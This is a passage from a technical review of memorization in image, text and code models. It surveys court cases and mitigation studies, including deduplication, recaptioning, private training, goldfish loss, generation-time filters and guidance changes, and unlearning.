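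Courts have started to disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. US courts had not yet faced the question when The Atlantic published *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). In that article, Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, said he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for creating one on request. The answer could matter a great deal to a company, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies.

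Research on network internals doesn't settle whether a model contains a training item or only instructions for producing it, and these may not be different things. A compressed image file is also a set of instructions for making a picture, and people readily say that it contains the picture. In a model, however, the instructions may be mixed with those for millions of other pictures and may work only some of the time. Almost any text has some tiny probability of coming out of a language model, so a probability above zero isn't enough to count as storage. The matched comparison is a better standard because it measures how much more probable the item is than it would be if the model had never trained on it, but the result is still a matter of degree. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report estimates that vary enormously between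 books and models, and they stress that these estimates depend entirely on the measurement procedure.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy. If a court applied the same approach to image models, pruning could change the outcome. After Chavhan and colleagues' method, none of the memorized pictures came back from its original caption, so extraction might not be straightforward for a user with only a text box. Yet 72% of the pictures were still recoverable, and under the technical definition the model had still memorized those. The kind of search that Kowalczuk and colleagues used requires access to the weights, which some companies keep private. The same pruned network might therefore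 count as containing a copy if its weights can be downloaded, but not if they are private.

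## Trials of changes to training: deduplication, recaptioning, private training and stopping early

Pruning a finished model can leave a memorized picture recoverable, so it would be better to prevent memorization in the first place. Developers can try to do this by changing the training data or how the model learns from it. Deduplication has the best evidence at full scale, but it does much less for models trained on small datasets, and it misses repeated material that the software doesn't recognise.

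### Finding near-duplicates among millions of pictures

Identical files are easy to find, but the same photograph usually appears on the web in several sizes and crops. Developers can find these near-duplicates by using a network such as CLIP to compare pictures. The main difficulty is the number of comparisons. OpenAI trained its image generator DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so checking every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons.

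OpenAI therefore first sorted the pictures into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this would cut the work about a thousandfold. In a test on a small part of the data, this method found 85% of duplicate pairs. In the remaining pairs, the two pictures were in different clusters. Clustering a different random sample changes the boundaries between clusters, so OpenAI repeated the process five times and found 97% of the pairs. The missing 3% should matter little for a picture with hundreds of copies, because each copy can be matched with many others.

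### OpenAI's trial on DALL-E 2

OpenAI noticed that internal predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. It generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, ranked them by similarity to the matching training pictures, and checked the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the images. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI gives the example of a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, where other training pictures show the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

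OpenAI then kept only one picture from each group of near-duplicates, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. It worried that this would harm the model, since pictures of one clock at different times might help a model learn to draw the time correctly. But when it trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated one, human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data. OpenAI repeated the test on that model with the same 50,000 prompts and found no copies, even when it compared each generated image with the whole training set.

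This is the strongest evidence for any change to training, because it comes from a full-size model and the change did not appear to reduce image quality. However, OpenAI seems to have generated only one image per prompt, so it would probably have missed a picture that the model reproduces once in a hundred attempts. Finding no copies in 50,000 images is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.006%, or one in 17,000. Outside researchers can't repeat the search because OpenAI has not published the training data.

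### Weaker results on CIFAR-10 and Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues got a much smaller benefit from deduplicating CIFAR-10. They removed 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures with a duplicate-finding tool, retrained, and generated about a million images. These reproduced 986 training pictures, down from 1,280. That is 23% fewer, but the dataset was also 11% smaller, so the share of training pictures recovered fell only from 2.6% to 2.2%. The comparison is rough because the 1,280 came from 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, while the team describes a single retrained model.

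The tool found no remaining duplicates of the 986 pictures, so something else must have caused the model to memorize them. In another test, the team added pictures of random noise to the training set and scored how well the model's loss distinguished them from similar pictures outside the training set. Some reached the highest possible score after two insertions. A high score doesn't mean the picture can be recovered, but a model can evidently retain information about an item with hardly any repetition.

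The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 at least partly deduplicated its training data. The model reproduced almost none of the heavily duplicated LAION pictures that Somepalli and colleagues had used to test version 1.4, though its new text encoder may explain part of the improvement. It still produced close matches to training pictures for 1.2% of ordinary users' prompts. Deduplication software easily finds hundreds of nearly identical pictures, but users' prompts could also lead the model to reproduce pictures with fewer or less obvious duplicates.

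### Finding repeated passages in text

Comparing whole documents can miss passages that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used one tool to find repeated passages and another to find similar documents.

The first tool joins the whole dataset into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". This puts the starting points of identical passages next to each other, so the software can find every repeat in one pass down the list. When two documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, the team deleted the shared passage from one of them.

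The second tool, MinHash, treats each document as a set of five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash estimates this from short numerical signatures, which is much faster than comparing the documents directly. With the team's settings, the chance of flagging a pair is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance of flagging a pair of documents is over 99% at a similarity of 0.8, but only about 30% at 0.7 and less than 2% at 0.6. The team then checked the flagged pairs with a slower comparison and removed the extra documents.

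The web collection C4 contained one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times, even though its developers had already tried to remove duplicates. Repeated passages made up 7% of C4's tokens and 19% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. With the original data, 1.93% of the generated tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing similar documents cut this to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages cut it to 0.14%, both at least tenfold reductions. The deduplicated models also predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original data.

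Carlini and colleagues tested the same models by prompting them with training passages and found a smaller benefit. The model trained on the original data completed 3.6% of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in that data, and the model trained on deduplicated data completed 1.2% of them. Passages that originally occurred at least 408 times were still easier to extract than the rest, probably because deduplication missed some of their copies.

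Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication might remove attribution but leave the content, because text giving attribution is often duplicated. For code, this could mean deleting the licence notice but training on the code beneath it.

### What text deduplication misses

Small edits can hide a repeated passage from both tools. Replacing 10 random tokens in a 100-token text changes about 40 of its 96 five-token sequences, which leaves the two versions with a similarity of only about 0.41. By the formula above, MinHash would flag such a pair less than once in 100,000 times. The two versions would also rarely share 50 consecutive tokens. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that a near-duplicate with this many changes still contributes well over half as much to memorization as an exact copy.

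*Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), shows how easily someone could exploit this. They studied copyright traps, which are invented passages that an author hides in a web page to detect whether a company has trained on it. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in each 100-token trap was generally enough to escape a 50-token matching rule, and the model still memorized the traps nearly as well as exact copies. Near-duplicates also occur naturally. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated passages had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed.

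The same problem probably affects code. Removing identical files is clearly not enough, since the passages that Copilot recited occurred in many different files.

### Why the benefit varies so much

Much of the difference between DALL-E 2 and CIFAR-10 probably comes from dataset size. A picture that occurs once in CIFAR-10 makes up one 50,000th of the training data. To have the same share of the 160 million pictures used for Stable Diffusion, a picture would have to occur 3,200 times. Every picture in a small dataset has a share that big, but in a large dataset only duplicated pictures do, so removing duplicates removes most of the risk. Nasr and colleagues also expected deduplication to work better at larger scale, because they had seen a stronger link between duplication and extraction in Stable Diffusion.

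The definition of a duplicate also matters. OpenAI removed near-duplicates even when they differed in meaningful ways, such as the clocks showing different times, which probably prevented many template copies. A stricter definition would have kept more data, but the model might still have memorized the clock.

The tenfold and threefold reductions for text come from different tests of the same models. Without a prompt, a model mostly copies the passages that were repeated most often, and deduplication affects these passages most. Carlini and colleagues instead gave each passage its own prompt, so a passage with ten copies counted as much as one with thirty.

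### Varying and shortening the captions

Models are most likely to reproduce duplicated pictures when the captions are also alike, so another option is to keep the pictures and vary the captions. Somepalli and colleagues tried this in fine-tuning experiments on 10,000 LAION pictures. They used BLIP to generate 20 captions per picture, and chose one of these or the original at random each time a picture came up.

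This reduced the copying score from 0.638 to 0.420 when the training data had no duplicates, and from 0.663 to 0.470 when it had duplicated pictures and captions. The score is the similarity that the top 5% of outputs exceed, so in both cases the share of outputs above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from more than 5% to less than 5%. Image quality hardly changed.

Corrupting the captions worked less well. When the training data had no duplicates, adding noise to the caption embeddings reduced the score to 0.560, and replacing some captions with random words reduced it to 0.565. Replacing or adding individual words at random made no difference.

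*Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead tested less specific captions. The language model GPT-3.5 shortened each one to about five words, so that "2-Ton Multi-Directional Roller Head Pipe Welding Stands" became "Pipe welding stands in action". In a similar fine-tuning experiment, this cut the copying score from 0.662 to 0.449 without affecting image quality. A rewrite that kept more detail gave a score of 0.529. A short caption fits many pictures, so even a model that fit its training data perfectly would have to average over more of them. But a model trained only on five-word captions may be worse at following detailed instructions, which the quality score would not detect.

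Many newer image generators train on machine-written captions, which could increase or reduce copying. In the Imagenette experiment, giving each picture one BLIP description led to more copying than any other kind of caption. Captioning software also tends to describe duplicates in nearly the same words, which would strengthen the link between caption and picture. Several different descriptions per picture should be safer than a single detailed one. Both studies fine-tuned a finished model on only 10,000 pictures, so they don't show how large either effect would be in a model trained from scratch on billions.

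### Training on altered pictures

Developers can also alter the pictures so that the network never trains on a clean original. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of each picture. In a mild version of this approach, Li and colleagues mixed 90% of a training picture's compressed form with 10% of an unrelated picture's, and also blended the embeddings of the two captions. With the original captions, blending reduced the copying score from 0.662 to 0.416. With the five-word captions, the score with blending was 0.374. Image quality improved slightly in both cases.

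At this strength, the captions seem to matter more than the unrelated picture in preventing copying. With only 10% of the unrelated picture, increasing the other caption's weight from 10% to 50% lowered the score from 0.417 to 0.374. The unrelated picture probably isn't what prevents copying, because a model that fit the blended data perfectly would output the original picture with a faint trace of another, which most people would still call a copy.

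Using equal parts of both pictures and both captions reduced the score to 0.257, but it also made the output much worse, raising FID to 62 from about 17 for ordinary fine-tuning. Hiding large parts of every picture might work better because it would withhold details that a copy needs, but the network would then have the harder task of learning what complete pictures look like from incomplete ones.

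### How differentially private training works

Deduplication and recaptioning work only if developers have correctly identified what makes an item risky. Differentially private training instead limits the influence of every item. Each update has four steps:

1. The software draws a random batch, giving every training item the same chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each item in the batch. The gradient is the list of parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's loss on that item.
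3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the limit is 1.5, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 1 stays the same.
4. It averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the model with the result.

A separate calculation keeps track of the total privacy loss, ε (epsilon). Take any two datasets that differ by one item, and any set of possible trained models. The guarantee is that

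P(result with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, including the item can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

The privacy guarantee of private training weakens for repeated items. If a passage occurs ten times and the software treats each copy as a separate item, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one copy becomes roughly ε = 10 for all ten together. Private training therefore works best on deduplicated data.

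### Private training of image and code models

Nasr and colleagues tried private training on CIFAR-10 in 2023, but training diverged every time, even at an ε of about 50, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Private training adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping limits the length of the useful signal. This makes private training harder for any large network, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because training also failed with clipping and no noise. The researchers did not find the cause, and they cite other work in which small diffusion models trained privately without much loss of quality.

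Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, had more success with code, though on an easier task. They fine-tuned six already trained code models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on 1,346 Python files from recent GitHub projects. They trained only small adapters, so there were far fewer parameters to add noise to. They tested each model with ordinary fine-tuning and with private fine-tuning at ε values of 10, 1 and 0.1.

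To measure memorization, the team took 3,000 random passages of 100 tokens from the training files, gave the model the first half of each and generated five continuations. They counted a passage as memorized if any continuation matched the second half exactly or nearly. They excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

Even the weakest privacy setting, ε = 10, reduced memorization considerably. Memorization fell by about 70% for licence notices, the kind of text the models had memorized most. It fell by nearly 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and if-statements. Stronger settings brought little further benefit. The team had already removed exact and near-duplicate files, but the models were still more likely to memorize snippets that occurred often.

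Catal and colleagues found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how well the models solved HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, or 45 problems based on the fine-tuning files. The privately trained models were slightly worse at predicting unseen code from the same projects. Training time and energy use did not change significantly.

With only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of ability. HumanEval mostly measures what a model learned before fine-tuning, so a model could score well on it even if private training had taught it very little. The higher prediction error suggests that the models learned less from the new files. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the much larger dataset each model was first trained on. A company could use this method to adapt an assistant to its private code, but the study doesn't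 show that a good code model can be trained privately from scratch.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes a simpler change for language models, called goldfish loss. Ordinary training penalises errors on every token, but goldfish loss ignores some of them, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. The paper explains why this interrupts long copies. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 where it has memorized the text and 0.95 where it relies on general knowledge. If training ignores every third token, the chance of reproducing 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%, but the chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77% to about 1%.

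The method has to ignore the same tokens each time a passage occurs. If it chose them at random, the model would learn the tokens ignored in one copy from other copies. It therefore chooses them by a fixed rule based on the preceding text. This may be a weakness for code, because a small edit could change which of the following tokens the rule ignores. The model might then learn the tokens ignored in one version of a function from another version.

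*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested goldfish loss, leaving 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers repeated book excerpts up to 128 times in the training data, then gave each model 50 tokens and compared its next 500 with the original using Rouge-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, whereas goldfish models always scored below 0.4. The goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard tests.

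At a rate of 2%, the ignored tokens are 50 tokens apart on average, or about five lines of code. A short function could fit between two of them, and a skipped bracket or keyword would often be easy to guess. The method should therefore protect a long file better than a short function. The model still learns the text on either side of each gap, so someone who supplied the missing tokens might recover much of the passage.

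### Stopping before copying begins

Small image models make good new pictures long before they start to copy, so developers can also stop training in between. They can choose when to stop by tracking the model's loss on pictures outside the training set. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this loss starts to rise some time before the model produces copies.

However, stopping just before the first complete copies appear may be too late to avoid the bland phase that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues observed, in which a model overuses common features. In their experiments, the loss on unseen data generally rose before this phase, so stopping at the first rise avoided it. But the two events were sometimes close together, so a developer who saved the model only occasionally could miss the right moment and end up with a model that passes a test for copies but makes bland pictures.

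This phase lasted longer in a face model with 63 million parameters than in one with 109 million, so choosing a smaller model to reduce copying could make the output less varied. FID, the usual measure of quality, got worse during this phase in the smaller model but not in the larger one, so it isn't a reliable sign of it. Models took longer to memorize datasets with more rare features, especially when the items varied in their overall kind rather than in small details.

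Stopping training early does little to prevent copying of heavily duplicated items, because a model can memorize them long before the rest. It also adds little protection for the largest image models if Marion and Wu are right that training for these models already ends far too early for widespread copying. Stopping early is most useful for small datasets, including those used to fine-tune a finished model.

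### Comparing and combining the methods

The table can't rank the methods by effect because the studies measured copying in different ways.

| Method | Cause it acts on | Measured effect | Cost | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication, DALL-E 2 | Duplicated pictures | A few hundred copies from 50,000 prompts, then none | Almost a quarter of the data | Hundreds of millions of pictures |
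| Deduplication, CIFAR-10 | Duplicated pictures | 1,280 recovered pictures, then 986 | 11% of the data | 50,000 small pictures |
| Deduplication, text | Repeated passages and documents | Copied tokens down from 1.93% to 0.14–0.19% | 3–7% of C4, no loss of accuracy | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Twenty captions per picture | Repeated links between a caption and a picture | Copying score down from 0.638 to 0.420 | Generating the captions | Fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures |
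| Five-word captions | Caption specificity | Copying score down from 0.662 to 0.449 | Less detail in captions | Fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures |
| Blended pictures and captions | Exact pairings of caption and picture | Copying score down from 0.662 to 0.416 | Poor images if blending is strong | Fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures |
| Private training, code | Influence of any single item | 20% to nearly 100% less memorization, by type of code | Slightly worse prediction | Fine-tuning on 1,346 files |
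| Goldfish loss | Learning every token of a passage | Rouge-L down from above 0.95 to below 0.4 | 2% of the training signal | 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Stopping early | Long training on a small dataset | No copies before about 300 steps per training picture | Little, if image quality has levelled off | Up to 32,768 small faces |

Developers can combine several of these methods, since they act on different causes. Somepalli and colleagues recommend merging large groups of duplicate pictures before training and giving the remaining near-duplicates varied captions. Developers can then use a loose test for near-duplicates, because recaptioning a picture by mistake does less harm than deleting it. Somepalli and colleagues also suggest reviewing some of the groups by hand, since users may reasonably expect a model to reproduce a famous painting or the Eiffel Tower.

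## Trials of filters and changes at generation time

A company can reduce copying by a finished model without changing the model's weights. It can compare each output with existing work and block matches, or change how the model generates outputs so that copies are less likely.

### How Copilot checks its suggestions

In June 2022, GitHub gave Copilot users a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), a match had to be at least 150 characters long, not counting spaces and line breaks. In *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, GitHub's Ryan Salva puts the threshold at 65 lexemes, which are single names, keywords, brackets or punctuation marks, similar to the "words" GitHub counted in its 2021 study.

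The threshold allows for standard ways of writing things. One of GitHub's examples is a line that starts a web page built with the React library:

`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

Thousands of public files contain this line, but it has only about 14 lexemes, so it is too short to count as a match by itself.

GitHub now checks each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, against an index of every public repository on its site. A short suggestion could therefore count as a match if it completes a longer passage that the programmer has begun. The search has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. GitHub updates it only every few months, so it can also miss recent code and code that its owner deleted before the last update.

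Copilot users can block matching suggestions or allow them with code referencing. When a programmer accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot records the address of each matching file and any licence it finds. In GitHub's sample log for FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, one matching file has the GNU General Public License and another has no identifiable licence. When GitHub introduced code referencing, it reported that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A reference therefore doesn't establish who wrote the code first.

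Business customers also have a legal reason to use these settings. GitHub promises to defend them against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they block matches. It later extended this protection to customers who allow matches but comply with the licences that Copilot cites.

GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code and that matches are much more common in nearly empty files, which it also found in 2021. GitHub based the 1% figure on earlier research and still repeats it without naming a model, so it may not describe the models Copilot uses today.

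### What the filter misses

The blocking setting doesn't work for Copilot's coding agent, which writes code on its own after a user assigns it a task. The agent's session logs highlight matches and link to the original code, even if the user has chosen to block matches (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot's command-line tool and its app builder, Spark, can also output matches or near matches despite the setting, and Spark provides no references.

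This gap matters because an agent can copy much more code than an autocomplete tool, as Meta's tests of whole-project generation showed for other agents. GitHub doesn't explain why its agent can't block matches. One possible reason is that the user loses little when an autocomplete tool drops a suggestion, while an agent would have to find another way to write the missing code before it could continue.

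Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022) that models can still output near copies when exact matches are blocked. A text filter is also poorly suited to catching functional memorization, where the wording differs from the original.

### Telling a chatbot not to copy

A simpler approach is to instruct the model not to copy. Aerni, Rando and colleagues tested this on chatbots from four companies in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the chatbots ordinary writing tasks, such as tutorials, film reviews and short stories, and compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text was in passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web.

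The team then repeated some of the tasks with an instruction that discouraged copying. The average fell from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters in a row, more than four times the length that Copilot's filter looks for.

The two results probably differ because many 50-character matches are stock phrases, which a model can easily reword. A 600-character match is much more likely to come from memorization. Code may be especially hard to reword, because a configuration file has to use exact names and commands. Without the instruction, six of the nine models the team examined had code in their longest copied passage, although none of the tasks explicitly asked for a program. One model copied 1,024 characters of code into a tutorial on setting up the Nginx web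 server.

Some companies also filter their chatbots' output. Aerni and colleagues saw Google's Gemini return a "recitation" error and OpenAI's models occasionally stop in the middle of a sentence. The Atlantic reported in 2026 that researchers had recovered long passages of books from deployed chatbots despite such safeguards.

### How guidance can lead to a copy

Image generators build a picture over dozens of steps, so developers can intervene before a copy is complete. Most of the methods they have tried act on classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly the caption pulls on the picture. At each step, the software combines the network's two noise predictions, one with an empty caption (ε₀) and one with the user's caption (ε₁):

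ε = ε₀ + s(ε₁ − ε₀)

The guidance scale s is usually about 7. At s = 0 the caption has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the prediction with the caption. Larger values exaggerate the caption's effect. If the prediction for one value in the picture is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives 0.9. A larger scale makes pictures fit their captions better, but it also pulls the output for a memorized caption more strongly towards its training picture.

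Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* that this amplified pull creates an "attraction basin". While the unfinished picture is inside it, guidance leads to the same training picture from almost any starting noise. With guidance off, the difference between the two predictions stayed large for a while, then dropped sharply. Turning guidance on after the drop usually produced a new picture.

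The change can be abrupt. Stable Diffusion's noise levels count down from 1,000, and the team's runs moved 20 levels at a time. With one memorized caption, starting guidance at level 779 or earlier produced a copy, but starting it one step later, at 759, produced a new picture. For the same caption, the turning point varied with the starting noise.

If a model fit its training data perfectly, a caption unique to one picture would have no such turning point, and even late guidance would pull towards that picture. The escape that Jain and colleagues observed is further evidence that trained networks only approximate the exact solution.

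### Changing the prompt or delaying guidance

Jain and colleagues leave guidance off until the difference between the two predictions reaches its first low point. In a second version, they start with a negative guidance scale, which pushes the picture away from the caption and out of the basin sooner. They compared both versions with several earlier methods on Webster's 500 captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The third column of the table gives the similarity that the top 5% of outputs exceeded, and the last column gives the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its caption.

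| Method | Average SSCD similarity | Top 5% exceed | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Adding random words | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.305 |
| Adding random numbers | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.307 |
| Adjusting the caption's embedding | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.309 |
| Reducing attention to words that trigger copies | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.311 |
| Delaying guidance | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.290 |
| Negative guidance, then normal guidance | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.287 |

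Every method lowered the average similarity considerably, but most hardly changed the worst cases. Even with negative guidance, one output in twenty had a similarity above 0.87, well into the range of near-exact copies.

Reducing attention to trigger words did best here, but its developers had designed it for these captions. On a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures, this method lowered the top-5% figure only from 0.65 to 0.60, while delayed guidance lowered it to 0.29. The turning point in that model came at the same noise level for every caption, which made it easier to choose when to start guidance. The results suggest that a method's success depends partly on why the model memorized the pictures.

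Delaying guidance also requires a way to recognize memorized captions, because ordinary captions have no turning point to wait for. Jain and colleagues suggest measuring the caption's effect at the first step, or generating the picture twice.

### Copies that resurface during generation

Changing the prompt affects generation only through the caption, and guidance continues at full strength. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that this may not be enough to prevent copying. They added random tokens or adjusted the caption's embedding before generation began, then followed some pictures step by step. The changes weakened the pull towards the training image at first, but the pictures later drifted back towards it.

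Their own method therefore monitors every step. It measures how far the unfinished picture moves and compares that distance with the normal range for the same step, estimated from 50 ordinary captions. Memorized captions tend to produce unusually large moves because guidance multiplies their strong effect on the picture. When a move is abnormal, the method rescales the picture to bring it back towards the normal range. It makes only limited corrections when signs of copying are weak, but keeps correcting throughout generation when they are strong. Applying the full correction to a weak case damaged the picture and brought back traces of the copied image.

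On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no output from a memorized caption had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 after this correction, which added only about 0.01 seconds to the 1.74 seconds needed for each image. This result is much better than a low average because it includes the worst cases. It doesn't rule out partial copies, since an image with a copied foreground can score below 0.5.

The method detects memorized captions more accurately when it can examine more pictures. With eight random starts per caption, it caught over 99% of the memorized captions while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. With a single start, which is all a request for one picture provides, it caught about 90%. The correction could still eliminate all the measured copies because some of the 500 captions produce copies only from particular starts.

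Huang and colleagues also warn against relying on CLIP scores. An exact copy usually fits its caption very well, so a method that fails to prevent copying can still score very well. A low copying rate can be just as misleading if the model avoids copying by ignoring the prompt. They found that delayed guidance often led the model to ignore the prompt, so researchers need to look at the pictures as well as both scores.

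### Keeping the prompt's content

*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent copying while strengthening the caption's useful content. During the first few steps, the method spreads the attention each token receives over neighbouring tokens. Throughout generation, it also doubles the weight of the caption's words and cuts the weight of the padding after the first end marker to a tenth.

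Spreading attention across neighbouring tokens prevents the extra weight from strengthening the original trigger. With the narrowest setting, a token keeps about 40% of its attention and passes the rest to its neighbours. Doubling the weights raises that token to only about 80% of its original attention, although the caption's words together receive about twice as much as before.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a wider setting reduced average similarity from 0.55 to 0.21, while the CLIP score fell from 0.303 to 0.269. Changing the weights without spreading the attention gave almost the same similarity, with a CLIP score of 0.260. Most of the reduction in copying therefore came from the new weights, and spreading the attention mainly helped the picture follow the prompt. This fits Kim and No's finding that the repeated end markers in the padding help trigger copies.

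Joo and colleagues also tested whether their method works only by weakening guidance. They separated the direction of the caption's guidance from its strength. Changing only the strength lowered similarity from 0.55 to 0.50, while changing only the direction lowered it to 0.34. So the strength of guidance doesn't fully explain copying, although this test changed the strength much less than turning guidance off would.

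The team applied the same settings to DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder and works directly on pixels. Template copies fell from 39% to 20% of 144 images, but the images also matched their captions less well. The method also improved results on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

An operator can avoid altering most ordinary pictures by using the method only on captions that a detector flags. With a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary captions, average image quality for ordinary prompts barely changed. But average similarity for memorized captions fell only to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when the team treated every caption. The operator has to choose between missing some memorized captions and altering many pictures that were never at risk.

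Researchers have tested most of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, often with the same 500 captions. This makes the results easier to compare but leaves little evidence about how well the methods work on newer models or on copies that nobody has found yet.

### Blocking a copy without removing it

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so Stable Diffusion still had as much memorized after Huang and colleagues reduced its measured copying rate to zero. Because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the correction, these methods protect reliably only when a company controls the software that generates the pictures.

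Copilot's match rate is also a poor measure of memorization. A match may be code that any programmer would write, or code published after the model finished training. The rate would miss any memorized function that no user has prompted the model to produce, or that is missing from GitHub's index. Turning on the filter changes how many copies users see, but doesn't show how many the model could produce.

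The detectors for image models come somewhat closer to measuring memorization, because an unusually strong response to a caption suggests that the network has linked that caption to a particular picture. But each check covers only one caption, so it misses any memorized picture that the network has not linked to that caption.

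## Trials of unlearning: removing an item from a trained model

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen item. It can stop most copying of that item within minutes, sometimes with little loss of quality. Most researchers check only whether familiar prompts still produce the item, so it is much less certain that the item has been removed from the model.

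### The standard that unlearning should meet

Under the strict standard, the model should behave as if it had never trained on the item. The sure way to do this is to delete the item and its near-duplicates from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is rarely practical. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 900 to 1,800 days on one high-end graphics processor to retrain a language model, compared with a minute or two for a few unlearning updates.

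Most trials use a weaker test, checking only whether the model still produces the item when prompted for it. A broken model that outputs only blank lines would pass. So would a model that avoids the item so strongly that someone could tell it had been trained on the item.

Even a model that meets the strict standard may sometimes produce the item. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, fine-tuned the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 8,600 examples, including 300 to be unlearned later. They also trained a copy without those 300. They tried to extract each of the 300 from both models, using six kinds of prompt and five completions per prompt. The model trained on all the examples reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from 201 of the 300, compared with 11 for the copy trained without them.

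On a second code collection, the figures were 188 and 50. The copy may have predicted some of that code, or memorized it during its original training, whose effects this comparison does not remove.

### Redirecting a caption

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) train an image model to respond to one prompt as it already responds to another. To remove the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, for instance, they train the model to produce ordinary cats when a prompt names Grumpy Cat. At each training step, the model predicts the noise in a noisy picture of an ordinary cat twice, once with the caption "photo of a cat" and once with "photo of a Grumpy Cat". Training holds the first prediction fixed and moves the second towards it, until adding "Grumpy" to the caption makes almost no difference to the prediction.

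To remove a memorized picture, the team needed replacement prompts that described similar content without making the model reproduce the picture. ChatGPT wrote paraphrases of the original caption, but many of them still produced the memorized picture. The team therefore added the three paraphrases that led to the most copying to the prompts it wanted to change, and used the ten that led to the least as replacements. It generated 1,000 pictures from those ten, discarded any copies and trained the model on the rest.

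The researchers tried removing eight pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorized. The share of outputs with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 to the memorized picture fell from an average of 60.1% to 0.3%. For the "Ann Graham Lotz" picture, it fell from 26.5% to zero. Removing an item takes about five minutes.

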